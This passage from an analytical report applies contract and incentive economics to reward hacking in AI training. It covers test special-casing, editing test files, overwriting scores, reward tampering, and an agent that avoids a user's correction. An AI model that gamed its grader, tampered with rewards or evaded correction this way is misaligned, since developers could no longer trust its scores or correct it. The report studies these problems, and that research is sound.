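Budde shows that the remaining share of the surplus is then cos² θ multiplied by 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²). A perfectly congruent measure with rσ² = |g|² keeps half of the surplus, as the noiseless measures in the toy cases do. Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise, which is right for the risk-neutral agent in his survey but not in general.

### Actions that differ in difficulty

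The cosine measures the loss correctly only if all actions are equally hard for the agent and none makes another easier or harder. Gibbons warns that this assumption excludes actions that compete for the agent's attention. The agent in the toy case therefore neglects work because it is unpaid, not because of the crowding out that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

Differences in difficulty can change the results a great deal. Suppose that in the manipulation case the useless action takes a tenth as much effort as the useful one, much as typing in five expected dates takes less work than writing a converter. The agent now does ten units of the useless action for each unit of the useful one. The surplus is b − 5.5b², the best bonus falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and the contract yields only 9 percent of the best attainable surplus. The squared cosine is still 50 percent, because f and g haven't changed.

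Interactions between actions can also reduce the damage. Budde takes the manipulation case but makes the two actions complements, so that doing one lowers the cost of doing more of the other:

C = a1² − a1·a2 + a2².

Even an ideal agent would then do some of the useless action, because it makes the useful one easier. The best choice is a1 = 2/3 and a2 = 1/3, which gives a surplus of 1/3. With the best bonus on P, the agent does half a unit of each action and the surplus is 1/4, so the contract achieves three quarters of the maximum surplus instead of half.

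Budde's more general index accounts for costs and gives the correct figure of 3/4. It equals the squared cosine of the angle between the ideal and induced actions, as he describes it, only after the actions are redefined to be independent and equally costly, and the redefined actions may have no natural meaning. Without that redefinition, the squared cosine for these numbers is 0.9. Swapping f and g also leaves the general index unchanged. With the same costs, the neglect case therefore keeps three quarters of its surplus too, so correcting for costs does not distinguish neglect from manipulation.

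With a risk-averse agent, even the ranking of measures can fail. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, compares measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, |g|²/σ², and proves that the congruent measure is always the best only if all tasks are equally difficult and do not interact. Otherwise, the best measure emphasises some tasks more than their value warrants, and its arrow can be almost at right angles to value's arrow.

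Budde compares a congruent measure, a1, with a manipulable measure, a1 + a2, that has the same signal-to-noise ratio. If r is greater than 2, the principal does better with the manipulable measure. Because each action makes the other easier, rewarding both produces more work for a given amount of risk, and the extra work outweighs the poorer mix.

Wang and Huang suggest that developers could compute a reward model's weight on each quality and ask experts or users for the true weights. The model's weights would come from automatic differentiation, which calculates how the score responds to small changes. A cosine could also be calculated from these two lists. But a developer would still need to know how easily training produces each behaviour, which is the closest counterpart to the worker's costs. Without this information, a developer using the index could miss a small flaw in the reward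 that is very easy to exploit.

### Adding a second measure

If one measure has the wrong weights, the principal can combine it with others. Feltham and Xie derived the best bonus for each measure. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) uses their result to define congruence for a set of measures. The bonuses create a composite measure whose weights are a weighted sum of the original measures' weights, and the best bonuses bring this composite as close as possible to value. If some weighted sum equals f exactly, a risk-neutral agent does the ideal work.

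In the neglect case, the principal can fix the problem by adding a second measure equal to a2, with a bonus of 1. In the manipulation case, the principal can add a detector equal to a2 and give it a bonus of −1. This penalty cancels the reward for the useless action, so the bonus on P can safely rise from 0.5 to 1.

A measure can have both flaws at once. Suppose V = a1 + a2 and P = a1 + a3, so P omits one useful action and rewards one useless action. The best attainable surplus is 1.

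| Measures in the contract | Best bonuses | Actions (a1, a2, a3) | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P alone | 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| P and a record of a2 | 0.5 and 1 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| P and a detector of a3 | 1 and −1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| P, the record and the detector | 1, 1 and −1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

Recording the neglected work adds 0.5 to the surplus, and detecting the manipulation adds 0.25. This order depends on the value of the neglected work. If a unit of a2 added only 0.5 to value, recording it would add 0.125, less than detecting the manipulation. George Baker's 2000 paper separates the question of which available measure yields the highest surplus from the question of how much a firm should pay to develop a better one. The gains in the table are the most a principal should pay for each addition.

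An imperfect detector can also work. In the two-action manipulation case, suppose the detector also responds at half strength to honest work, so it records ½a1 + a2. Bonuses of 2 on P and −2 on the detector still produce the ideal actions. But the larger bonuses magnify any noise in the two measures, which makes this fix expensive if the agent dislikes risk.

Measures can be congruent together even if none is congruent on its own. In the neglect case, a1 and a2 are equally poor measures separately but perfect together. Kaarbøe and Olsen find a related effect when a worker's future career depends on signals that no contract can include. If career concerns already push the worker towards quality, a bonus on a measure that overweights quantity can produce a higher surplus than a bonus on a perfectly congruent one.

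Budde's 2007 paper applies this theory to the balanced scorecard, a management tool that combines financial measures with others, such as customer surveys. He calls a set of measures balanced if the agent cannot change one measure without also changing another measure or value. He proves that a balanced set always allows an ideal contract with a risk-neutral agent. Under that contract, a manager cannot raise the total reward without affecting value. The scorecard's inventors, Kaplan and Norton, had worried that a formula would overpay managers who did well on only a few objectives. Budde finds no support for this worry as long as the scorecard is balanced and the firm chooses the right bonuses. If every measure in the set is needed and a court cannot verify one of them, a formal contract can no longer achieve the ideal.

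Balance is a strict condition because it covers every action the agent could take, including those the principal has never thought of. Suppose a coding agent finds a way to edit the file that contains its tests. This new action has a positive weight in P and no weight in V. If none of the other measures responds to the edit, the set is no longer balanced, and the previously ideal bonuses now reward the agent for editing its tests.

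## Raising the score without doing the work

An agent that edits its own tests earns its reward through an action the principal may never have considered. Principals can foresee some other kinds of manipulation, and some kinds change only what the agent reports about its work. Economists have modelled these cases separately, but in all of them much depends on how hard the shortcut is for the agent compared with doing the work.

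### Window dressing, opportunism and false reports

Window dressing is an action that counts towards the measure but adds nothing to value. In Feltham and Xie's vector model, it has a weight in g and none in f. The principal knows about the action when setting the reward. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a website that ranks restaurants partly by their reviews. The owners know restaurants can pay for favourable reviews, so they can give reviews less weight from the start.

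Gibbs and colleagues describe a subtler form of manipulation, opportunism, which is harder to plan for because the agent finds the shortcut after the principal has set the reward. A coding agent may notice halfway through a task that it can open the file of expected answers. The principal can still lower b as a precaution, and someone who later reads the log of the agent's actions could correct the score.

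An agent can also falsify the report of its work. *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation* (Crocker and Slemrod, 2006) describes how Nortel, a telecommunications company, promised its executives bonuses if the company returned to profit. It paid out more than $50 million after reporting a profit for the first half of 2003. The next year it announced that it would revise its earnings downwards and fired its chief executive and seven other senior managers.

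In Crocker and Slemrod's model, the owner of a firm sees only the profit that the manager reports. The manager's cost of falsifying the report starts at zero and rises with the size of the lie. A small enough exaggeration costs almost nothing, so any bonus that rises with reported profit will lead the manager to exaggerate at least a little. A flat salary would produce honest reports but no incentive to work. Crocker and Slemrod conclude that the best contract has to allow some falsification. In their worked example, managers exaggerate most when profit is about 37 percent of its maximum and not at all at either extreme. Reported profit still rises with true profit, so anyone who understands the contract can work out the truth, but the falsification still uses up resources.

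Some contracts prevent falsification altogether. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) finds that the best of these usually ignores differences between low outcomes, then responds by less than one unit to each additional unit of outcome. Such a contract can prevent falsification only if even a small lie costs something. The principal may still do better with a contract that allows some falsification.

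Manipulating a report can even help the principal. *Performance Measure Manipulation* (Demski, 1998) models a manager who can shift a unit of output from one period's report to another's. An auditor prevents any shift that might later be detected, so the manager can make one only by knowing the next period's output in advance. If only a hard-working manager gains this knowledge, smooth reports are a sign of hard work, and the principal may want to encourage them. Under other assumptions, the shift is harmless, does little enough damage that the principal tolerates it, or destroys so much information that the principal changes the incentives to stop it. Because the helpful case requires a manipulation that idle managers can't carry out, it is a poor guide to shortcuts like the table of five dates, which takes less skill than the honest work.

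### The cost of the shortcut

A single model shows why the cost of manipulation matters so much. Suppose the agent can work (a) or manipulate (m). Both raise the score, but only work adds value:

V = a, and P = a + m.

Work costs the agent a²/2 and manipulation costs k·m²/2, so a small k means a cheap shortcut. The agent chooses a and m to maximise

b(a + m) − a²/2 − k·m²/2.

An extra unit of work earns b and costs a, so the agent works until a = b. An extra unit of manipulation earns b and costs k·m, so m = b/k. The surplus is value minus both costs,

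b − b²/2 − b²/(2k),

and it is largest at

b* = k/(1 + k).

Setting k = 1 gives the manipulation case from the start of this report. If the agent could not manipulate at all, the best bonus would be 1 and the surplus would be 0.5.

| Cost of the shortcut, k | Best bonus, b*, and work, a | Manipulation, m | Score, a + m | Surplus at b* | Surplus at b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.45 |
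| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.045 | −4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.005 | −49.5 |

With k = 0.1, the agent does ten times as much manipulation as work. A principal who overlooks the shortcut and pays b = 1 gets a surplus of −4.5. Even a principal who knows about it and pays the best bonus gets little surplus, because that bonus is so small that it produces hardly any work. The score at the best bonus is 1 in every row, so the principal can't tell from the score whether the agent is mostly working or mostly manipulating.

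*Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation* (Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic, 2014) uses the same pair of quadratic costs. Its counterpart of k reflects how well a company's governance deters managers from misreporting earnings. The model is more complicated, since managers differ in ability and the best contract pays a rising amount for each extra dollar of reported earnings. It still predicts, as the table does, that output and firm value are higher and manipulation is lower when manipulation is more costly.

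If work costs c·a²/2, the best bonus becomes k/(k + c), and the agent does c/k units of manipulation for each unit of work. Doubling the difficulty of the work (c) therefore has the same effect on this ratio as halving the cost of the shortcut (k).

The model also covers opportunism. Suppose the shortcut with k = 0.1 is open in only one task in ten, and the agent learns whether it is open before acting. The expected surplus is then b − b², the same as if a shortcut with k = 1 were open in every task. A rare but very easy shortcut can therefore force the principal to halve the bonus on all tasks, including those where the agent cannot manipulate the measure.

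An agent with a direct interest in value manipulates less. In Crocker and Slemrod's model, the manager owns a share of the firm, and the larger this share, the less the owner has to rely on bonuses for reported profit. A manager who owned the whole firm would need no bonus and would report honestly. If the agent in the simpler model receives a share s of value as well as the bonus, it chooses a = s + b and m = b/k, and the best bonus falls to (1 − s)k/(1 + k). With s = 0.5 and k = 0.1, manipulation halves and the surplus rises from 0.045 to 0.386. Nearly all of this gain comes from the share, which would produce a surplus of 0.375 without a bonus. In Wang and Huang's model of AI agents, the closest counterpart to s is 1 − λ, the weight an agent puts on real value. When shortcuts are easy, raising this weight may achieve more than adjusting the reward.

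### What could stand for k in a trained model

Manipulation doesn't tire a trained model, so k has to stand for something else. The closest counterpart is probably how rarely the model's attempts include a successful shortcut, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. This depends on whether the model can see the tests or write to the grader's files, how many steps it must get right to complete the shortcut, and whether earlier training has made it reluctant to use the shortcut. A monitor that penalises some of the manipulation it catches also makes the shortcut less rewarding.

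Hardening raises k directly. Greater capability makes both shortcuts and honest solutions easier to find, so it could shift the mix either way, depending on how easy one is to find relative to the other. Treating k as fixed also leaves out feedback that can change it during training. Once training has rewarded a shortcut, the model tries it more often and so is more likely to be rewarded for it again.

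The surplus of −4.5 doesn't apply to AI either, because it consists mostly of wasted effort, which matters little to the developer of a trained model. Shortcuts that replace the work are a bigger problem.

### When the shortcut replaces the work

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model allows for this by giving the agent a fixed amount of effort, so time spent on a shortcut can't be spent on anything else. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark.

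If only the test counts, the student cheats. But if each mark is half the grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. The student therefore studies, even though studying is the slower way to raise either mark.

Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. No weighting of the two marks will make this student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that more complicated grading rules can't help either, as long as a better mark never lowers the grade. A penalty for detected cheating doesn't meet this condition, so it could still work.

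Combining two measures helps most when real work raises both and each shortcut raises only one. For example, special-casing the visible tests raises the score on those tests but not on held-out ones. If an agent can overwrite the final score, changing how the measures are weighted makes no difference.

This research belongs to strategic classification, a field that studies how people adapt to algorithms that evaluate them, such as those used in credit scoring. Much of the earlier work treated all such adaptation as gaming, but Kleinberg and Raghavan distinguish gaming from real improvement. The relative effort of the two also matters in later models. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), moving the pass mark changes who manipulates and who improves, but the general pattern depends only on how much effort each action takes and how effective it is. People just short of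 the pass mark choose manipulation because it takes less effort, even though it may fail and improvement is certain to work.

Repeated evaluation can favour improvement over gaming. In a single round, no classifier can induce people to improve if a unit of improvement takes more effort than a unit of gaming. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that if people look ahead and keep some of what they gain, the effective effort of improvement falls to a fraction 1 − βγ of the original, where β measures foresight, γ measures retention, and both are below 1. If both are 0.9, the fraction is 0.19, so improvement can compete with gaming even when it takes five times the effort. The same might hold for a model that trains on many tasks, since the ability to write a date converter is useful on later tasks, unlike a table of five dates. But a general method of altering graders would also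 be useful on later tasks, and repetition would then favour manipulation.

### Paths from action to score

Some writers on AI safety separate exploiting a flawed reward from interfering with the process that produces it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call the second "reward tampering" in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example grid world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants diamonds but no rocks. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its reward sets both to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds, which is tampering with the reward function. In another version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, which is tampering with the function's input.

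Everitt and colleagues represent these cases with causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from the agent's action to whatever it affects. The user hopes the action will earn the reward by changing the world. Tampering takes another path, in which the action changes the reward function or its input. If a diagram contains no such path, the agent has no incentive to tamper. A tampering path shows only that the agent may have an incentive, because each arrow represents a possible effect.

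Developers can isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold against ever more capable agents. They would rather change what the agent optimises. For example, an agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function gains nothing by making its future reward function more generous. But it may still resist correction. Suppose the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds, and the user will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one designed to ignore this effect doesn't avoid the user, so it is corrected and ends up collecting diamonds.

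These designs don't prevent special-casing. A table of expected answers raises the score along the path the developer intended, from action to code to pass rate, but without increasing value. So a test that covers both special-casing and tampering is whether the action would raise the score even if value stayed the same.

| Action by a coding agent | Adds value? | Raises the score? | Path to the score |
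| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a working date converter | Yes | Yes | Through code that works for any date |
| Writing a table of the five expected answers | No | Yes | Through code that works only for the tested dates |
| Rewriting the tests so that any code passes | No | Yes | Through the grader |
| Making the code easier to read | Yes | No | None |

The last row shows why neglect is different. Readable code adds value without affecting the score, so the agent has no incentive to write it.

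Strategic classification relies on a similar causal distinction. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. A developer therefore needs to know how a change in the agent's behaviour would affect value.

Some actions mix useful work with manipulation. In a long answer with one useful paragraph and three of padding, for example, only the padding is manipulation. Not every change to a test is tampering, either. If the agent corrects a wrong expected answer, the change can raise the score and also give the developer a better test. Everitt and colleagues allow for such cases by defining tampering relative to what the user assumes the agent will leave alone.

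### Wang and Huang's capability threshold

Wang and Huang conjecture that once an agent's capability passes a threshold, it moves from the Goodhart regime to the Campbell regime, where it degrades the evaluation used to judge it.

Wang and Huang first assume that as an agent becomes more capable, its evaluation covers the same number of qualities or fewer, because longer and more complex output is harder to check. This could happen without any strategy on the agent's part. They then suppose that the agent can also use some of its budget to make its output harder to assess, which leaves less for production. An agent with a small budget spends all of it on production, where the first units of effort bring very large returns. These returns diminish as the budget grows, until at some threshold the agent gains by degrading the evaluation. Just above that threshold, a more capable agent may leave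 the principal worse off, which they call a "capability trap".

Wang and Huang acknowledge that the proof is incomplete because they have not shown that the net benefit of manipulation moves steadily in one direction as capability grows. A more basic problem seems to be that hiding a quality from the evaluator lowers the agent's payoff, because their model rewards the agent for each quality the evaluation covers, on top of any weight the agent gives to real value. In the earlier coding example, correctness had an effective weight of 1 and readability 0.5, and the agent's highest possible payoff was 1.118. If the agent made correctness impossible to assess, correctness's weight would fall to 0.5 and the highest payoff to 0.707, even if hiding it took no effort. Wang and Huang refer to a gaming payoff that grows with capability, but the agent's objective contains no such term.

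A threshold can also arise outside their model. In the model with cost k, suppose the agent must first put in a fixed effort F to find the shortcut. Once found, the shortcut is worth b²/(2k) to the agent, so the search is worthwhile only if k is below b²/(2F). With b = 1 and F = 2, the agent doesn't manipulate until k drops below 0.25, and then it immediately does more than 4 units of manipulation. If greater capability lowers k or F, a developer could see no manipulation in a series of AI models and a lot of it in the next. The algebra doesn't show where the threshold would lie for a real system.

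Test tampering fits neither regime. In the Goodhart regime the evaluation is fixed, and the Campbell regime doesn't include changes to the evaluator's code. Elsewhere, Wang and Huang describe their conjectures as an extension to agents that can modify their own evaluation, but the only modification they analyse is producing output that is hard to judge.

### Keeping the scoring rule secret

An agent that doesn't know how its score is calculated may be unable to exploit it. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the exam questions. Ederer and colleagues discuss this argument and more recent examples, including one in which American law schools knew the exact formula behind an influential ranking. Some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their median admission scores, or created make-work jobs for their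 own graduates to improve their employment figures.

In Ederer and colleagues' model, the agent finds one of the two useful tasks easier, and the principal doesn't know which. If the principal announces the bonuses in advance, no menu of linear contracts will get both types of agent to work on both tasks. If a coin toss instead decides which task earns the higher bonus, and the agent has to work without knowing the result, an agent who dislikes risk will do some of each task as insurance.

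Secrecy exposes the agent to more risk, and the principal has to pay the agent for bearing it. For any secretive contract, a transparent one can produce the same total effort with less risk. Secrecy is not worth its cost if the principal already knows the agent's preferences, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the principal has little need for balance between the tasks. It works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent is very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise.

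The reliance on risk aversion is a serious limitation for AI systems. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises its expected reward, so it would treat a coin toss between two bonuses the same as their average. If it found one task even slightly easier, it would still do only that task.

In this model, secrecy corrects neglect. It prevents manipulation only if it raises k. Held-out tests raise k for special-casing. If the tested dates could be any in the past century, a complete table would need more than 36,000 entries, and writing the converter would be easier. But keeping the dates secret doesn't stop an agent from overwriting the recorded score, since it can do that without knowing the dates.

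Secrecy may not last either. Kleinberg and Raghavan observe that information about a rule tends to leak through the decisions it produces, and that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. A model in training receives scores for very many attempts, and those scores can gradually reveal what the grader rewards. Held-out tests avoid this leak only as long as developers keep the test results out of training.

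## How economists tell neglect from manipulation in data

A theorist can specify in a model how much each action adds to the measure and to value, but a researcher studying a real organisation usually observes neither. Courty and Marschke (2011), in *Measuring Government Performance*, reviewed studies of how agents respond to performance measures. Researchers often find that agents changed their behaviour to raise a measure, but they can seldom show that the change did harm, because that requires knowing what the agents would otherwise have achieved.

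### The before-and-after test

Courty and Marschke had earlier devised a test that needs no data on actions. It compares the correlation between the measure and the organisation's true goal before and after rewards depend on the measure. The correlation should hold if agents respond only with work that serves the goal, and fall if they respond in other ways. George Baker expected such a fall for school tests once teachers had a reason to teach to them.

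Suppose that job-training agencies differ only in the quality of their work, q, and that the performance measure P and the value V both equal q when P is not rewarded. When P is rewarded, each agency might inflate its figures by some amount m, or lose some value n by neglecting work that P does not record. Let m and n vary between agencies as much as q does, and independently of it.

| | Measure, P | Value, V | Correlation of P and V |
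| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward | q | q | 1 |
| Reward leads to manipulation | q + m | q | 0.71 |
| Reward leads to neglect | q | q − n | 0.71 |

The correlation falls equally in both cases because correlation, like the cosine in George Baker's model, is symmetric in P and V. A lower correlation is therefore evidence of distortion, but it does not show whether the distortion is neglect or manipulation. Regressing V on P would distinguish the two here, since the slope falls to 0.5 under manipulation and stays at 1 under neglect. But if the better agencies also neglected more, the slope would fall under neglect too.

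The test can also miss distortion. If every agency inflated its figures by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

Courty and Marschke applied the test to a federal programme under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), in which local agencies trained disadvantaged workers and won awards based on trainees' results. In 1990 the programme began to replace measures taken on the day a trainee left with measures taken three months later. Courty and Marschke compared how strongly these follow-up measures were linked to the programme's goal before and after the change, and found some evidence of distortion. Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag, who later used the same test in *Testing for distortions in performance measures*, call that evidence weak.

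Sloof and van Praag studied listed American firms that began, mostly in the mid-1990s, to reward executives for economic value added, roughly profit minus a charge for the capital a firm uses. Because firms choose whether to adopt this measure and economic conditions change in the meantime, they used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at adopting firms with the change at other firms over the same period. They concluded that the measure is distorted and leads to gaming.

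Sloof and van Praag use "gaming" to mean unproductive effort that easily raises the measure. The test cannot establish that gaming occurred, because executives who did useful short-term work but neglected long-term investment would also weaken the link between the measure and the firm's value, even if none of their effort was unproductive.

### Reporting dates in job training

The details of a contract provide better evidence of manipulation. If agents do something that makes sense only because of how the contract's formula works, a researcher can call it manipulation without estimating the value of everything else they do.

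Marschke and Courty, in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found such behaviour in the same job-training programme before the 1990 reform. An agency had 90 days after training ended to report whether a trainee had a job. The best way to raise the employment rate was to report trainees with jobs immediately, report others on the day they found one, and wait until the 90th day to report anyone still unemployed. The agencies' reporting dates fitted this strategy. It raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent, although reporting later does nothing for a trainee.

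The end of the programme year gave agencies another choice. Each one won an award if its employment rate for the year met a standard, and it could report its remaining unemployed trainees before the year ended or leave them for the next. Suppose the standard is 60 percent, and an agency has reported 100 trainees and has 25 unemployed ones left:

| Trainees with jobs, out of the 100 reported | Unemployed trainees to report this year | Result |
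| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | All 25 | The rate falls to 64 percent, which still wins the award |
| 66 | 10 | The rate falls to exactly 60 percent |
| 55 | All 25 | The award is already lost, so next year starts with a clean slate |

We would therefore expect agencies near the standard to wait longer to report unemployed trainees than agencies far above or below it. Marschke and Courty found that agencies did report these trainees sooner when the agency was doing either very well or very badly. This pattern is hard to explain by anything about the trainees.

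*Measuring Government Performance* distinguishes "accounting manipulation", which only raises the measure, from "gaming", which also wastes resources or does harm. A principal who knows how much accounting manipulation adds can expect a higher score, but should try to stop gaming. The job-training delays seem to have been gaming. Training raised earnings less at the agencies that used these tactics more. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, when the programme year ended, and people who trained in June gained less. Marschke and Courty infer that staff took time away from training to manipulate the figures, which would mean that the manipulation also caused neglect.

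Timing doesn't always distinguish neglect from manipulation. In a 1998 study that Courty and Marschke review, Paul Oyer found that firms' sales vary more at the end of the financial year, when the firms calculate salespeople's bonuses. Salespeople may have manipulated the measure by only changing the dates on their reports, or they may have misallocated real effort by working harder in some months than in others.

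Neglect is harder to establish because it leaves no suspicious entry in the records. Critics of the job-training programme feared that agencies would enrol the people most likely to find work anyway, and some studies found that managers did prefer them. But this preference reduced the programme's benefit only if those applicants gained less from training than the people the agencies turned away.

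Officials also suspected that a measure of cost per job found was discouraging longer courses, so they dropped it. Agencies then offered more classroom vocational training, the longest and most expensive of the main kinds. Average earnings gains fell because this kind of training raised earnings least. The cost measure had apparently discouraged a poor use of money, although it may also have led agencies to skimp on the courses they did offer.

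Neglect can occur without any visible decline in the neglected work. Jobcentre Plus, a British public employment agency, gave teams bonuses for five targets, some of which tracked their work more precisely than others. The bonuses increased the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on measures of quality. They seem more likely to have failed to encourage work on quality than to have drawn effort away from it.

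### Reallocation, coaching and cheating in schools

Researchers have found both neglect and manipulation in Chicago's schools. In 1996–97, the city introduced a policy that held schools and students to account for test scores. Brian Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that math and reading scores then rose sharply. But teachers also spent less time on science and social studies, which mattered less under the policy. They placed more students in special education and made more students repeat a year before the policy required it.

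The move away from science is neglect, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Teachers can also reallocate time within a subject, toward the topics that usually appear in the test. Daniel Koretz's *Limitations in the Use of Achievement Tests as Measures of Educators' Productivity* (2002) distinguishes this reallocation from coaching, which concentrates on details of the test itself. Some coaching is useful, such as making sure an unfamiliar question format doesn't confuse students. Practice in ruling out implausible multiple-choice answers is closer to manipulation, since it raises the score without teaching the subject.

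A second test can help to separate neglect from manipulation, as held-out tests do for AI-written code. Real learning of the tested topics should carry over to another test of those topics, while gains from coaching should shrink when the format changes. Jacob found that the policy did not improve younger students' results on a separate state exam that carried no such consequences. His analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains on the rewarded test came from skills specific to that test and from greater student effort. But the two exams differed in content as well as format, so the lack of gains on the state exam does not show how much of the improvement came from coaching.

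Derek Neal (2013) argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System to Pursue Two Objectives* that a test used to reward teachers has to resemble earlier tests if scores are to be comparable over time, but that this resemblance makes coaching worthwhile. Neal recommends using a separate test, with no rewards attached, to track what students know.

Some teachers went further and altered their students' answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for two signs of this in Chicago classrooms. One was an unusual jump in scores that disappeared the next year, as would happen if the students hadn't learned anything. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as many students giving the same answers to a run of questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

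Either sign can occur by chance or have an innocent explanation. A gifted teacher may produce a large jump in scores, and classmates may give the same wrong answers because they share a misunderstanding. But the two signs should seldom occur together in honest classrooms, so Jacob and Levitt used the excess of classrooms with both to estimate how many teachers or administrators had cheated. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms a year. The true figure may be higher because the method can miss teachers who change only a few answers. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

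In 2002, Chicago's schools checked the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under closer control. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the method had flagged for likely cheating. They held steady in classrooms with large gains but normal answers, and in classrooms that officials had picked at random. The retest is stronger evidence than the before-and-after correlation because it gives a result for each classroom and distinguishes good teachers from dishonest ones.

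### How car dealerships responded to each problem

Economists can also ask agents about the two problems separately. Gibbs and colleagues received 1,057 completed surveys from owners and managers at 326 American car dealerships. Managers rated each of their performance measures from 1 to 5 on questions about cooperation, short-term focus and manipulation.

Dealerships seemed to take both problems into account when they set bonuses. One-point better ratings for cooperation and resistance to manipulation were associated with bonuses about $11,300 and $8,800 larger, respectively. These estimates allow for differences between jobs and for managers who earned no bonus. Short-term focus made no clear difference. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that dealers may want their managers to concentrate on immediate sales, in which case the focus wasn't a distortion.

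Managers thought that missing a target was more likely to harm their pay rises, promotion prospects or independence when the measure was easy to manipulate. Gibbs and colleagues found no comparable pattern for the questions about distortion. They argue that a firm can correct for predictable distortion when it sets the bonus, but has to deter opportunism afterwards. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that a manager who misses a target that was easy to inflate must have done very badly. The survey data don't show which explanation is right, and they measure managers' beliefs rather than their behavior.

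### Moving from one route to another

A principal who blocks one kind of manipulation may get another kind, or neglect. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on American company accounts. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, compared two ways of raising reported profit. A firm can adjust its accounts, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their debts. It can also change its operations, for example by discounting to bring sales forward, producing more than it needs so that each unit appears cheaper to make, or cutting research and advertising.

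Accounting adjustments increased from 1987 until the Act and then fell. Changes in real activity had been declining before the Act and increased after it. Firms that only just met an important profit target showed the same shift. The scandals may have contributed to the shift, since they made auditors and investors more suspicious at about the same time.

The real changes may do more harm than the accounting adjustments they replaced. Producing unwanted goods is manipulation, and it wastes materials and labour as well as misleading investors. Cutting useful research is neglect, since research appears in this year's profit only as a cost. So a rule that reduced manipulation of the accounts may have increased both manipulation and neglect in the business itself.

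The model with cost k from the previous section does not by itself predict this shift. If an agent has two shortcuts with separate costs, each unit of the measure earns b whichever shortcut produces it, so blocking one does not change the agent's use of the other. The shift could occur because the agent needs to reach a fixed target and has to make up the loss elsewhere. It could also occur because the principal trusts the measure more after blocking a shortcut and raises b, which makes every remaining shortcut more attractive.

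Job training went through a similar change. The follow-up measures made it harder to exploit the reporting date, but there is some evidence that agencies then used quick fixes, such as transport allowances, to keep people in work until the new measurement date. An allowance can be useful, so this was mostly misallocated effort, whereas the earlier delays were plain manipulation. Courty describes the programme's history as a feedback loop in which local managers learn to game a measure, the federal agency finds out and revises it, and new gaming may follow.

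### Formal definitions of reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) tries to define when a reward in reinforcement learning can go wrong in this way. It compares a proxy reward with the true reward, which correspond to P and V. The pair is hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving) such that P is higher under one and V is higher under the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change in policy that increases P can never reduce V.

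Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If P rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because P scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. If P rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But the robot still has no reason to clean the kitchen, so neglect can occur even with an unhackable measure.

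This exception disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. P falls from 1 under the first policy to 0.5 under the second, while V rises from 1 to 1.5, so the pair is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is possible, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Language models choose their words partly at random, so by this definition almost any measure that omits something is hackable.

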